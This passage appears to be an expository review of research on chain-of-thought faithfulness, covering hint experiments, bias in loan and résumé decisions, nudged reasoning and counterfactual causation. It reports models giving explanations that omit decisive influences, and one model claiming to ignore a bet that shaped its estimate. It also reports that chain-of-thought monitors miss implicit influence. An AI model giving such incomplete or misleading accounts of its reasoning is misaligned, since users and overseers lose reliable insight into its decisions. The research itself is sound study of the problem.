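With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached about 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. In the latest version, which goes up to *k* = 32, Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 0.8 on every collection tested. The curves for the metadata and black-squares hints mostly stayed flat or rose slowly, with clear increases only for Qwen and for Llama 3.2 3B on StrategyQA. Zaman and Srivastava take a rising curve as a sign that explanations are incomplete and a flat one as a sign that they are unfaithful. By their own standard,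 many of the explanations that omitted the metadata and black-squares hints were unfaithful.

The rising curves are weaker evidence than they appear. The formula rises with *k* whenever a model sometimes credits the hint, as the example with 10 runs shows. In the original test, Gemma credited the professor in about 18 percent of its switched answers. At that rate, the probability of at least one acknowledgement in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.82¹⁶, or about 0.96. Repetition alone could therefore account for the 0.9, even if no single explanation became more complete.

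The judge's errors also matter more here. In the annotated sample, it reported an acknowledgement in 9 of the 84 texts where people found none. If it made such errors at random, 16 texts with no real acknowledgement would produce at least one false report with probability 0.84. The flat curves show that the errors can't be spread that evenly across hints, but they could still inflate the results for the professor hint, where a text may mention the professor without relying on the suggestion.

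A user normally receives only one explanation. If it omits the hint, it doesn't help the user that one of fifteen others would have mentioned it. Repeated sampling is more useful to an auditor, who can look for the occasional explanation that mentions the hint.

### Influence that passes through the text

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a hint could change the answer by changing the reasoning, even when the reasoning did not mention it. This kind of indirect influence is called mediation. Let *x* be the original question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint. Let *c* be the text that the model wrote without the hint and *c*ₕ the text that it wrote with it. If *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the hinted answer, the two effects are the averages, over many questions, of

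direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the model sees the hint but is given the reasoning it wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the model doesn't see the hint but is given the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. If the probability starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.30 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.25.

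With the professor hint, the 95 percent confidence interval for the indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning text, excluded zero for all three small models on all three collections. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, but smaller for Llama 3 8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The reasoning also lowered the combined probability of the other options, and on that measure the indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often. The black-squares hint acted mainly through the text, while the metadata hint mainly had a direct effect, which makes sense because it gives the answer.

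The larger models showed a similar pattern with the professor hint. The indirect effect was significant for Llama 3.3 70B on both collections and for Qwen on StrategyQA. On OpenbookQA, all of Qwen's explanations contained hint-related words, so the researchers had none without them to analyse. With the metadata hint, Qwen's indirect effect was negative, so its reasoning made it less likely to choose the hinted answer.

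These results suggest that the reasoning text sometimes affects the model's answer, rather than always being added after the model has decided. But they do not show that the stated reasons had that effect. When the text ends with its conclusion, a model that reads it may simply repeat that conclusion. Separating the effect of the reasons from the effect of the conclusion would require removing the stated answer and keeping the reasons.

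A further analysis suggests that the hint remained active while the models wrote. The researchers took explanations that never used words such as "Stanford" or "professor" and applied the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. Such words still appeared among the top five candidates at some layers, often where the model wrote "however", referred to its answer or began a numbered step. This shows that information about the hint was present, but not that it changed what the model wrote.

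### What the argument establishes about biases

Two published examples show how much an explanation's content can matter. In one, a model first said that fossilised wood in an Arizona desert was evidence of an ancient desert. After a professor's hint, it answered that the wood showed there had once been a forest. The new explanation doesn't mention the professor, but its reasoning is sound and supports the correct answer. In the other example, a model had correctly said that a computer needs a closed electrical path. After a metadata hint, it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore "open". That explanation is misleading even if the text helped produce the answer, because it presents a bad argument as the reason for an answer that the hint supplied.

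The incompleteness view allows for both cases. In the abstract of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava say that "the absence of hint words alone does not prove unfaithfulness", though they do not claim that all such reasoning is faithful. They describe the usual test as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. They also warn that training models to do well on it may produce models that mention hints without describing their decisions more accurately.

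Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation needs enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the model's prediction. An explanation that cites debt and income could meet that standard for one loan application but fail it for an otherwise identical application from someone of a different religion. Much of the disagreement arises because people who call the omission unfaithful expect the explanation to cover both applications.

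The two sides have moved closer on what an explanation must include. In 2025, Barez and colleagues required it to disclose "all the relevant causal aspects" of a conclusion. In their 2026 version, they ask for "all critical causal aspects". They also acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests based on hints can overstate how unfaithful explanations are, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. They class explanations driven by hints as actively misleading, but not those that omit an internal shortcut. One of their examples of a shortcut is a model that added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, but said it had added the digits and carried the one. That classification is generous because the model described a different procedure from the one it used.

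The experiments with hints apply only partly to biases in hiring or lending. Three of the five models are very small, and failing to mention a hint strong enough to change an answer by itself is hard to dismiss as a minor omission. Most of the loan decisions would have been the same whatever the applicant's religion or ethnicity, so the financial factors named in the text probably decided them. In the few cases where religion or ethnicity changed the decision, the omitted factor was as important as a hint.

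An explanation may not need to be complete to be useful for monitoring. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports experiments suggesting that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. An auditor who read hundreds of explanations of loan decisions might find a few that cited religion and investigate further, even though most of the applicants affected by the bias would receive an explanation that never mentioned it.

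## The view that the text is real reasoning that was tilted

On the third view, a biasing feature affects the decision by changing the reasoning. The reasons the model writes down do influence its answer, but the feature affects which reasons come up. Similarly, a recruiter who likes one candidate may see a long career as an asset, then wonder whether another candidate with the same career is too senior. Both thoughts are reasonable, and either could decide the matter.

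In *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) describe how this could work in a language model. With each sentence, the model in effect chooses which part of the prompt to discuss, which fact to recall, how to frame it, and whether to go back over an earlier step. Several continuations are often sensible, and a name or hint that makes one of them slightly more likely can bias the whole text without appearing in it.

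### Why the text may never mention the feature

Bogdan and colleagues suggest asking why a chain of thought mentions anything at all. Training for correct answers favours sentences that help the model reach them. A sentence can help by recording the result of a calculation, such as that the hexadecimal number 66666 is 419,430 in decimal. It can also recall a fact for later steps to use, repeat part of a long prompt, or question an earlier step.

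A model may leave a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B" out of its reasoning because mentioning it would not help. The hint is already in the prompt and requires no calculation, and many of the texts in these experiments are so short that the model is unlikely to lose track of it. Repeating the hint is mainly useful when the model reconsiders its answer, and models do often mention it then, in sentences that begin "Wait, the professor suggested answer B".

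This explanation is more convincing for hints than for race or gender. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that training may also make models less likely to disclose that they rely on stereotypes. Usefulness alone also doesn't explain why Grok 4.1 Fast tended to mention a loan applicant's background only to call it irrelevant.

### How small changes add up

Bogdan and colleagues give the example of a sentence that supports one answer and has a 5 percent chance of appearing, which rises to 10 percent when a hint favours that answer. Suppose a text has 20 places where such a sentence could appear, the chances are independent, and the model gives that answer if it writes at least three such sentences. The model then has about an 8 percent chance of giving that answer without the hint and a 32 percent chance with it. The hint makes the favoured answer about four times as likely by adding only sentences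 that the model sometimes writes without it.

Real sentences are not independent, because the model writes each one in response to those before it. Bogdan and colleagues also say that they have only a hunch that the shifts are small and have not tested it systematically.

### The transplant experiment

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning written under the influence of a hint would sway a model that had not seen the hint. They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Each hint said that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each,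 they picked a text that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

They cut this text after its first sentence, pasted that sentence into a prompt containing the question but no hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. If *p*ᵢ is the share of continuations that give the hinted answer after *i* pasted sentences, and *p*₀ is the share with none, then

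effect of the first *i* sentences = *p*ᵢ − *p*₀.

The prompt never contains the hint, so any effect must come from the pasted text. For example, if the model gives the hinted answer 10 percent of the time with no pasted text and 30 percent of the time with 8 of the text's 30 sentences pasted in, those 8 sentences have added 20 percentage points.

The share usually rose gradually through the text, without a jump at any one sentence. The model also did not immediately reject the borrowed reasoning, as it might have if the hint had produced obviously bad logic. A 2026 blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, reports that the average share for 28 of the questions rose from 30 percent with no pasted text to 99 percent with all of it.

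The 99 percent figure is unsurprising, because a complete text usually contains an argument for its conclusion and may include the conclusion itself. The gradual rise before that point is more informative, but it doesn't show how much the hint contributed. The researchers selected texts that ended in the hinted answer, and the model sometimes reached the same answer without a hint. Texts from those unhinted runs would probably have raised the share too.

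The blog post reports a related check on two smaller models, which were given either the 14B model's hinted reasoning or its correct, unhinted reasoning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the hinted reasoning raised how often the model gave the hinted answer by 63 points, and the correct reasoning raised how often it gave the correct answer by 57. In Qwen3-1.7B, the increases were 47 and 48 points. These results show that the text influences the answer whether or not a hint shaped it. The post also reports that the 47 problems in the original data came from 38 different questions.

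Other comparisons also show that the hint changes the text. The word "Wait", which this model often writes when it is about to reconsider, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. Bogdan and colleagues also report that the sentences that most increase the probability of the hinted answer tend to be the ones whose own probability the hint changes most. This result connects the two parts of their account, that the hint makes certain sentences more likely and that those sentences then move the answer. They also tested whether the hint worked only by interfering with the correction of errors, and found no evidence that it did.

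### The same method applied to résumés

Macar and colleagues then studied hiring decisions, using the résumés and prompts that Karvonen and Marks had compiled. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé again came in four versions, for Black and White men and women. The method works only if decisions vary from run to run, so the researchers chose eight résumés that the model sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected. On average, it offered an interview 46 percent of the time.

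They generated 500 texts for each version of each résumé, 16,000 in total. From every sentence in every text, they had the model continue once more and recorded the new decision. They also replaced the names and pronouns and grouped sentences with similar meanings into clusters. The effect of a cluster *C* is

effect(*C*) = average over sentences in *C* of [*p*(yes after the sentence) − *p*(yes before it)].

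A single continuation reveals little about a single sentence's effect, but averaging over many similar sentences gives a usable estimate. It also avoids overstating a sentence's effect, as simple counting would. For example, texts that contain "Therefore, the answer is no" end in rejection 99 percent of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier text has already led to that decision.

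On one résumé, the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 points. Macar and colleagues think it reminds the model that it is not deciding whether to hire the candidate, so it can apply lower standards. On another résumé, "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance by 2.7 points. Some of the smaller effects are probably noise, since "Okay, let's see" lowered the chance by 1.6 points on one résumé and raised it by 2.0 on another.

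The researchers next compared the texts about the Black woman with those about the White man, because earlier work had found the largest gap between these two groups. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often in the texts about the Black woman. The correlation between a cluster's effect and the difference in its frequency between the two sets of texts was 0.25 (*p* = 0.004). This is weak, since one quantity accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other, but noise in the estimated effects would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

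In the published examples, the sentence about whether to interview the candidate was among the most helpful on seven of the eight résumés, and on all seven it appeared more often for the Black woman. One exception was a remark about being bilingual in English and Spanish, which also appeared more often for her even though it lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 points on one résumé.

Finally, the researchers used a regression to estimate how much of the demographic effect passed through the text. In a standard mediation analysis,

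share carried by the text = (*c* − *c*′) / *c*,

where *c* is the gap in interview rates between the two candidates, and *c*′ is the gap that remains after the regression accounts for which sentences appeared. If a gap of 10 points fell to 2.25, for instance, the text would have carried 77.5 percent of it. That was the average share across the eight résumés, using 16 sentence clusters for each. The mediation was statistically significant for five of them.

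The regression is weaker evidence than the resampling because it cannot separate sentences that cause a decision from sentences that state it. If one of the 16 clusters contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the regression could attribute part of the gap to that sentence. The 77.5 percent average also includes the three résumés without significant mediation, and the share becomes unstable when the total gap is small. All of this evidence comes from one small model and from résumés chosen because the decision could go either way, which is where a slight tilt matters most. The study makes it plausible that much of the bias passed through the text in these cases, but the average is not a reliable estimate for other models or for ordinary hiring decisions.

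### How a stated reason can be a cause

Suppose Qwen3-8B writes that a candidate is too senior and then rejects him, but would have been less likely to mention his seniority if he had a different name. The name helped cause the remark, and the remark helped cause the rejection. A reader of the text learns a real reason for the decision, but not why the model raised this concern about him and not about another candidate with the same career.

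In nudged reasoning, the feature affects whether the stated reason comes up or how the model interprets it, whereas in a merely incomplete explanation, the stated reason would have counted the same way without the feature. The janitor's loan application fits the description of nudged reasoning, since the same income counted against him in one version and for him in the other.

If the bias works through the stated reasons, changing those reasons should change the decision. Another study tested this and also looked at whether biased answers come with visibly biased reasoning.

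### Biased answers with unbiased-looking reasoning

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested five language models with up to about 8 billion parameters on BBQ, a collection of 58,492 questions about 11 kinds of social bias. Some of the questions cannot be answered from the information given. In one example, two people of different races visit a restaurant that blows up, and the model has to say who did it. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. Other questions supply the missing fact, to see whether the model uses it or relies on a stereotype.

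Rajwal and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, judge whether each reasoning text was biased, then compared its labels with the final answers. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 in every category, and ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 for age, nationality and socioeconomic status. The researchers conclude that models with biased decisions do not always have biased thoughts.

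The limited correlation seems to count against the idea that bias passes through the text, but the study looked for reasoning that draws conclusions from traits such as race or religion, and nudged reasoning need not do that. For example, a text that calls a candidate too senior would look unbiased even if the candidate's name had prompted the remark. The result is therefore equally compatible with nudged reasoning and with a bias that bypasses the text.

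The labels were also imprecise. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, even one that went against the stereotype, and they treated Llama's judgments of the reasoning as ground truth. Random errors like these usually make a correlation look weaker.

Their experiment with changing the reasoning more directly supports the view that the text is real reasoning that was tilted. When the researchers added a model's own unbiased reasoning to the prompt, its answers generally became fairer, and adding biased reasoning made them less fair. Unbiased reasoning from a different model helped less. These results show that reasoning text can affect how biased an answer is, although the model may simply be following the conclusion given in the added text.

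### Evidence that the answer comes first

The main rival to this account is that the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early decisions in five models and four yes-or-no tasks. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the final answer from a model's activations just before the reasoning began. On most tasks, a probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most, the figure was 69 to 88 percent.

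Pushing a model's activations towards the opposite answer often changed its decision. Some of the explanations then contained invented premises, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow from them. Because those true premises do not support the new answer, they are unlikely to have caused it.

But a model can lean towards an answer without having settled on it. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with misleading text, more than half of every model's answers changed on one of the four tasks. They also had little success steering the one model they tested that was trained to reason at length, the type Macar and colleagues studied.

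The résumé experiment is another reason to doubt that the decision always comes before the reasoning. Each run of the same prompt starts from the same activations, yet Qwen3-8B accepted a candidate in some runs and rejected the same candidate in others. The runs differ only in the words the model sampled, so the prompt alone did not fix the decision.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to predict whether a model would switch its answer to match a hint. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes ranked a case where the model switched above one where it didn't 65 to 82 percent of the time. That is better than guessing, but the text could still affect the outcome.

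Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that the hint influences every sentence. In one test with Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99 percent accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95 percent near the end, but its accuracy fell close to chance in the middle. The information may be there in a form the probe cannot read, or the early sentences may carry the influence forward by themselves.

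Macar and colleagues accept that hinted reasoning is partly after the fact, since the hinted answer encourages reasons that support it. They still describe it as "a genuine, albeit biased, reasoning process", partly because hints fail to change the answer more than 80 percent of the time. That failure rate shows that models do not simply obey hints, but it is weak evidence about how they reason when a hint succeeds. The mediation tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* are more relevant, because in them, reasoning that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its effect. The reasoning could also be after the fact on easy questions, where the model decides early, and real but tilted on harder ones.

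### Why readers may miss the tilt

Macar and colleagues concede that it may be difficult to find a single lie in a nudged text. Every sentence about a candidate's experience can be true, and the bias may lie only in which facts the model chose and how it interpreted them. A reader who checked each statement against the résumé would then find no errors.

Other models can miss the flaw too. In informal tests, Bogdan and colleagues asked other models to find the flaw in hinted reasoning. Weaker models consistently found none. Even the leading models of the time often agreed with the flawed reasoning, although they could easily answer the same questions on their own. A classifier that only counted words told hinted from unhinted texts with 65 to 75 percent accuracy, somewhat better than chance, because the hinted texts contained fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe".

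In the blog post's tests, Qwen3-1.7B resisted hinted reasoning on 7 of 35 questions and correct reasoning on 6, generally where it already leaned towards another answer, so its resistance to the hinted reasoning apparently didn't come from detecting a flaw. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) found that even a monitor told which irrelevant detail to look for often missed its influence when the prompt mentioned the detail only in passing.

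Some tilted reasoning does include a false statement. In an example from *Value Leakage*, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet in which an estimate below 40 million would lead to a donation to a good cause. A summary of the model's reasoning shows it revising its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while claiming to ignore the bet. The bias affected when the model stopped revising. It is easier to notice here than in the résumé texts, because the reasoning mentions the bet and the revisions cast doubt on the claim that the model was ignoring it.

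Bogdan and colleagues argue that silent nudges can do only limited harm. To favour a sentence that serves a hidden aim, a model must detect, without writing anything down, that the sentence will help. This requirement would make complicated secret plans difficult, but it does little to prevent biased hiring, which requires only a slightly more favourable reading of a résumé with a certain name on it.

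## Whether an average effect shows what caused a single answer

All three views assume that the feature affected the answer being explained. But most of the evidence is averaged over many applications, and a small average effect shows little about any single application.

### Two situations with the same average

Suppose a model approves 50.0 percent of loan applications when they mention a minority religion and 46.3 percent when they mention a majority religion. These two rates are invented, but the difference of 3.7 percentage points matches the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues.

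This average could arise if religion raised every application's chance of approval from 0.463 to 0.500. Each explanation would then omit a slight influence. The same average could arise if religion decided 3.7 percent of the applications and made no difference to the rest. In that case, a few explanations would omit the deciding factor, and the others would omit nothing that affected the outcome.

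The number of discordant pairs, or flips, helps tell these situations apart. Suppose the model answers each version once. If its decisions are close to coin tosses, the answers will differ in about half of all pairs, in both directions. If religion decides a few cases and everything else is fixed, only 3.7 percent of pairs will flip, all in the same direction. Real results tend to fall between these extremes. Religion might also help some applicants and hurt others, and the average would then understate how often it matters.

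### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a measure for questions about single cases. The probability of necessity is the chance that a decision made with a feature present would not have been made without it. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what experiments can reveal about it. Let *p*₁ be the rate of the decision with the feature and *p*₀ the rate without it. Then the probability of necessity is

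at least max(0, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁)

and at most min(1, (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁).

The model in the example approves 500 of 1,000 applications that mention a minority religion. It would have approved 463 of them if they had mentioned a majority religion instead. At most 463 of the 500 approvals would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 37, or 7 percent, depended on the mention of a minority religion. All 500 could have depended on it, because the model would have rejected 537 of the 1,000 applications without it. The probability of necessity could therefore be anything from 0.07 to 1.

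| Example | Rate with feature | Rate without | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small average effect | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.07 to 1 |
| Strong cue | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.97 to 1 |
| One input, run many times | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.89 to 0.95 |

A strong cue could be a hint towards a wrong answer that the model rarely gives without it. If the model gives that answer 60 percent of the time with the hint and 2 percent without it, the hint was necessary for nearly all of the wrong answers given with it. Experimenters who use such hints can therefore fault individual explanations that don't mention the hint with some confidence, even if they run each question only once.

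The size of the average effect matters less than how it compares with the base rate. If a bias raises the approval rate by 3.7 points from 46.3 percent, the minimum probability that it caused a given approval is 0.07. The same rise from 1 percent gives a minimum of 0.79, because few of those approvals could have happened without the bias.

These bounds apply when nothing else that affects the decision varies with the feature, which holds if the paired versions differ only in religion. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions. If the feature never works against the applicant, for example, the probability of necessity equals the lower bound. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how partial knowledge of the causal structure can also narrow the range.

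Even a known probability of necessity may be an average over different cases. If religion never hurt a minority applicant, the probability would be 0.07 in both situations described above, whether each approval had a 7 percent chance of depending on religion or 7 percent of the approvals certainly depended on it and the rest did not.

Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a product harmed a particular person. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubled risk as a criterion for legal responsibility. When *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀, the lower bound exceeds one half, which meets the "more probable than not" standard. They regard the criterion as cautious because the true probability may be higher than the bound.

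They illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not. Those figures alone imply that at least 12.5 percent of the patients who died after taking the drug would have survived without it. Among patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. Together, the two data sets imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug. It is therefore possible to be certain what caused a particular outcome even when the average effect is small, but the average alone cannot establish that certainty.

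In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia cited a study that found that the odds of a death sentence were about 4.3 times as high for killing a White victim as for killing a Black one. The US Supreme Court upheld his sentence by five votes to four, holding that the statistics did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his own case.

### Flips that happen by chance

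If a model answers two versions of an application once each and its answers differ, the change in the text may not be the reason, because the answers might have differed even with identical text.

Some flips happen by chance when a model answers each version only once. To measure how often, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, had a language model make clinical decisions about 16 invented patients, with ten identical runs per case. Two runs of the same case gave different decisions 8.7 percent of the time. For example, the model recommended intensive care for a patient with signs of heart damage in one run but not in the next. The rate ranged from 2.2 percent for intensive care to 17.9 percent for whether to advise caution with controlled substances, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

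They also derived how a real effect changes the number of flips. If the model makes a decision with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For one case with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₀ in its two versions,

expected flip rate = average of the two rerun disagreement rates + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The last term is tiny when the effect is small. With probabilities of 0.500 and 0.463, the average rerun disagreement is 49.86 percent and the effect adds 0.14 percentage points. That increase in flips is too small to reveal religion's influence. McNemar's test can still detect an average effect because it compares the directions of the flips.

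A high flip rate therefore does not by itself show bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite their earlier audit of emergency triage, in which between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of decisions flipped when the patient's gender was changed, depending on the model. Without knowing how often the same models change their decisions when the same cases are rerun unaltered, we can't tell how many of those flips gender caused. In their later study, they measured how often the models changed their own answers and tested for differences between patients of different races and sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons across 17 models was significant after statistical correction.

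A low flip rate does not show fairness either. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a real effect can leave the flip rate within the range expected from reruns. Even a test of direction can miss effects that run opposite ways in different cases and cancel out.

### Recalculating the religion example

Chance probably explains some of the religion flips. Arcuschin and colleagues do not report how many pairs flipped in each direction, but we can calculate this from their other figures.

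The paper reports 2,500 pairs for the religion test, but the test probably used 1,490. The results table marks it as having stopped early because the evidence was already strong. Its 95 percent confidence interval extends 3.3 points on either side of the effect, but with 2,500 pairs it could extend no more than 2.8. The ethnicity test on the same model and task also stopped early and has an interval of the same width, and the paper reports 1,490 pairs for that test.

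With 1,490 pairs, an effect of 3.7 points means that flips in favour of the minority religion outnumbered the others by 55. The reported *p*-value then implies 121 flips, 88 in favour and 33 against. In the standard version of McNemar's test, which subtracts 1 from the difference as a correction,

(88 − 33 − 1)² / 121 = 24.1,

which corresponds to a *p*-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷, exactly the published figure. The same method also reproduces the *p*-values of the five other examples for which the paper gives the number of pairs. These counts are still a calculation and not reported data. If they are right, the surplus of about 92 flips that follows from 2,500 pairs is too high.

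The surplus gives a minimum for how often religion mattered. If neither answer in a flip depended on religion, the two runs differed only by chance. Such flips are equally likely in both directions and should roughly cancel out, so the surplus of 55, or 45 percent of the 121 flips, must come from flips in which at least one answer depended on religion.

A model that cited religion whenever it was decisive would therefore have cited it in at least about 45 percent of the flips. Claude Sonnet 4 cited it in 12.4 percent. That figure appears to count single responses, so as many as 25 percent of the pairs could contain a citation, which is still well below 45 percent. Some of the explanations must have omitted religion when it had decided the answer, although we can't tell which ones from the data.

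Given random variation in the number of flips, the 95 percent range for the share that religion decided is about 30 to 61 percent. Tests that stop early also tend to overstate effects, because they stop when the results happen to look strong. The true minimum could therefore be closer to the rate at which the model cited religion.

The same calculation gives very different results for other biases. For Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority ethnicity in lending, it implies 117 flips in favour and 28 against, so ethnicity was decisive in at least 61 percent of those flips. The model cited ethnicity in only 1.7 percent of responses, so many of the explanations almost certainly omitted a deciding factor.

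For Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for women in university admissions, the calculation implies 126 flips in favour of women and 71 against, which puts the minimum share decided by gender at only 28 percent. If gender decided only that share, a model that cited it every time it mattered would still fall below the 30 percent limit and count as having an unverbalized bias. Gemini cited gender in 10.9 percent of responses, which could be up to 22 percent of pairs. Because the 28 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points, these figures do not clearly show that any explanation left out a deciding factor.

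Religion decided an answer in at least 55 of the 88 flips that favoured the minority religion, so it probably affected a flip picked at random from that group. For ethnicity, the figure is at least 89 of 117. But the published examples may not be typical, and religion or ethnicity could have decided the approval, the rejection or both. To show that the explanation for the rejection was misleading, an applicant would need to know which.

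### The same dispute about people

Psychologists argued over the same inference in the 1970s. Nisbett and Wilson claimed in 1977 that people often misreport what influenced their behaviour. In one of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words that the researchers expected to prompt certain answers later. For example, students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. When the students explained their answers, they almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known detergent.

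Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that a difference between groups does not show what influenced each person. Some students would have named Tide without the word pair, and their explanations may have been correct. Each student also experienced only one condition, so none could observe the difference the researchers based their conclusion on.

The bounds on the probability of necessity make this objection more precise. With rates of 20 and 10 percent, the word pairs were necessary for at least half of the expected answers, and possibly for all of them. Up to half of the students who gave those answers might have given them anyway, so nobody can tell which students were wrong about their reasons. But if the word pairs decided at least half of the answers and almost nobody mentioned them, many of the explanations must have left out a deciding influence. The calculation for religion supports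 a similar conclusion, though the gap between how often the feature mattered and how often the model cited it is smaller.

Nisbett and Wilson could not take a student back to the moment before the question and ask it again without the word pair. Researchers can run a language model on both versions of an application as often as they like, but the results still don't show how the model would have answered in the original run if it had been given the other version.

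### What "the same run" means

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a separate program called a sampler picks one at random using those probabilities. Working out what the model would have produced in the same run without the feature requires changing the probabilities while keeping the randomness the same, and the probabilities alone do not determine how to do this.

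Suppose a model either approves or rejects an application, and the probability of approval is 0.500 when the applicant belongs to the minority religion and 0.463 when the applicant belongs to the majority religion. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and approves if the number is below that probability. A draw of 0.30 leads to approval in both versions. Religion makes a difference only for draws between 0.463 and 0.500, which make up about 7% of the draws that lead to approval in the minority version, so the probability of necessity is about 0.07.

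Suppose instead the sampler lists the more likely option first, with approval first if there is a tie. For the minority religion, it still approves on draws below 0.500. For the majority religion, rejection is more likely, so it comes first and covers all draws below 0.537. Every draw that led to approval for the minority religion, including 0.30, now leads to rejection for the majority religion, so the probability of necessity is 1.

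Both samplers approve each version at exactly the same rate, so no experiment that counts decisions could distinguish them. Yet religion was necessary for a particular approval under one sampler and not under the other. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) makes the general point that two causal models can predict the same results for every intervention but different counterfactual outcomes in a given case.

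Researchers can settle the question by choosing a rule for the randomness. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a method called Gumbel-max. The sampler generates a random number *u* for each option, from a distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and picks the option with the largest value of

log(probability of the option) + *u*.

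This produces the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. To find out what would have happened under a different prompt, the researchers reuse the same random numbers with that prompt's probabilities. With only two options, the method always gives the lower bound, which is 0.07 in the loan example.

Chatzi and colleagues note that using the same random seed, the number that starts the random generator, is not enough when the two inputs have different lengths. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same seed for all their runs, but adding or changing a sentence about religion can change an application's length, so the two answers in a pair are not necessarily the same run with and without the feature.

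Changing one detail can alter the rest of a model's answer even when the random numbers used to sample it stay the same. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and reused the same numbers. The new story began identically but ended with a reunion with a lost love instead of regret. In another test, they had the model invent people for a census, then changed those people's sex. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. This pattern wasn't visible in the original data, where men and women had exactly the same median income.

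The method still depends on using Gumbel-max, a choice that the model's behaviour does not dictate. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible, and defend theirs as simple and well established in research on decision-making. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that Gumbel-max always makes the piece of text that the model originally produced more likely to appear again. The method therefore leans towards finding that a feature made no difference.

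An operator who knew exactly how the real sampler worked could reconstruct its behaviour. But then the answer might depend on the order the software lists its options in, which has nothing to do with how the model treats religion. For most purposes, it is more useful to know how much the feature changed the probability of the decision on that particular application.

### Designs that support a claim about one answer

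Researchers can estimate this change in probability by running both versions of one application many times. If the model approves the application in 95 of 100 runs with the feature and in 10 of 100 without it, the feature was necessary for between 89 and 95 percent of the approvals in runs that included it, whichever sampler the model uses. With only 100 runs per version, random error could lower the minimum to about 80 percent, which is still strong evidence about any one of those approvals.

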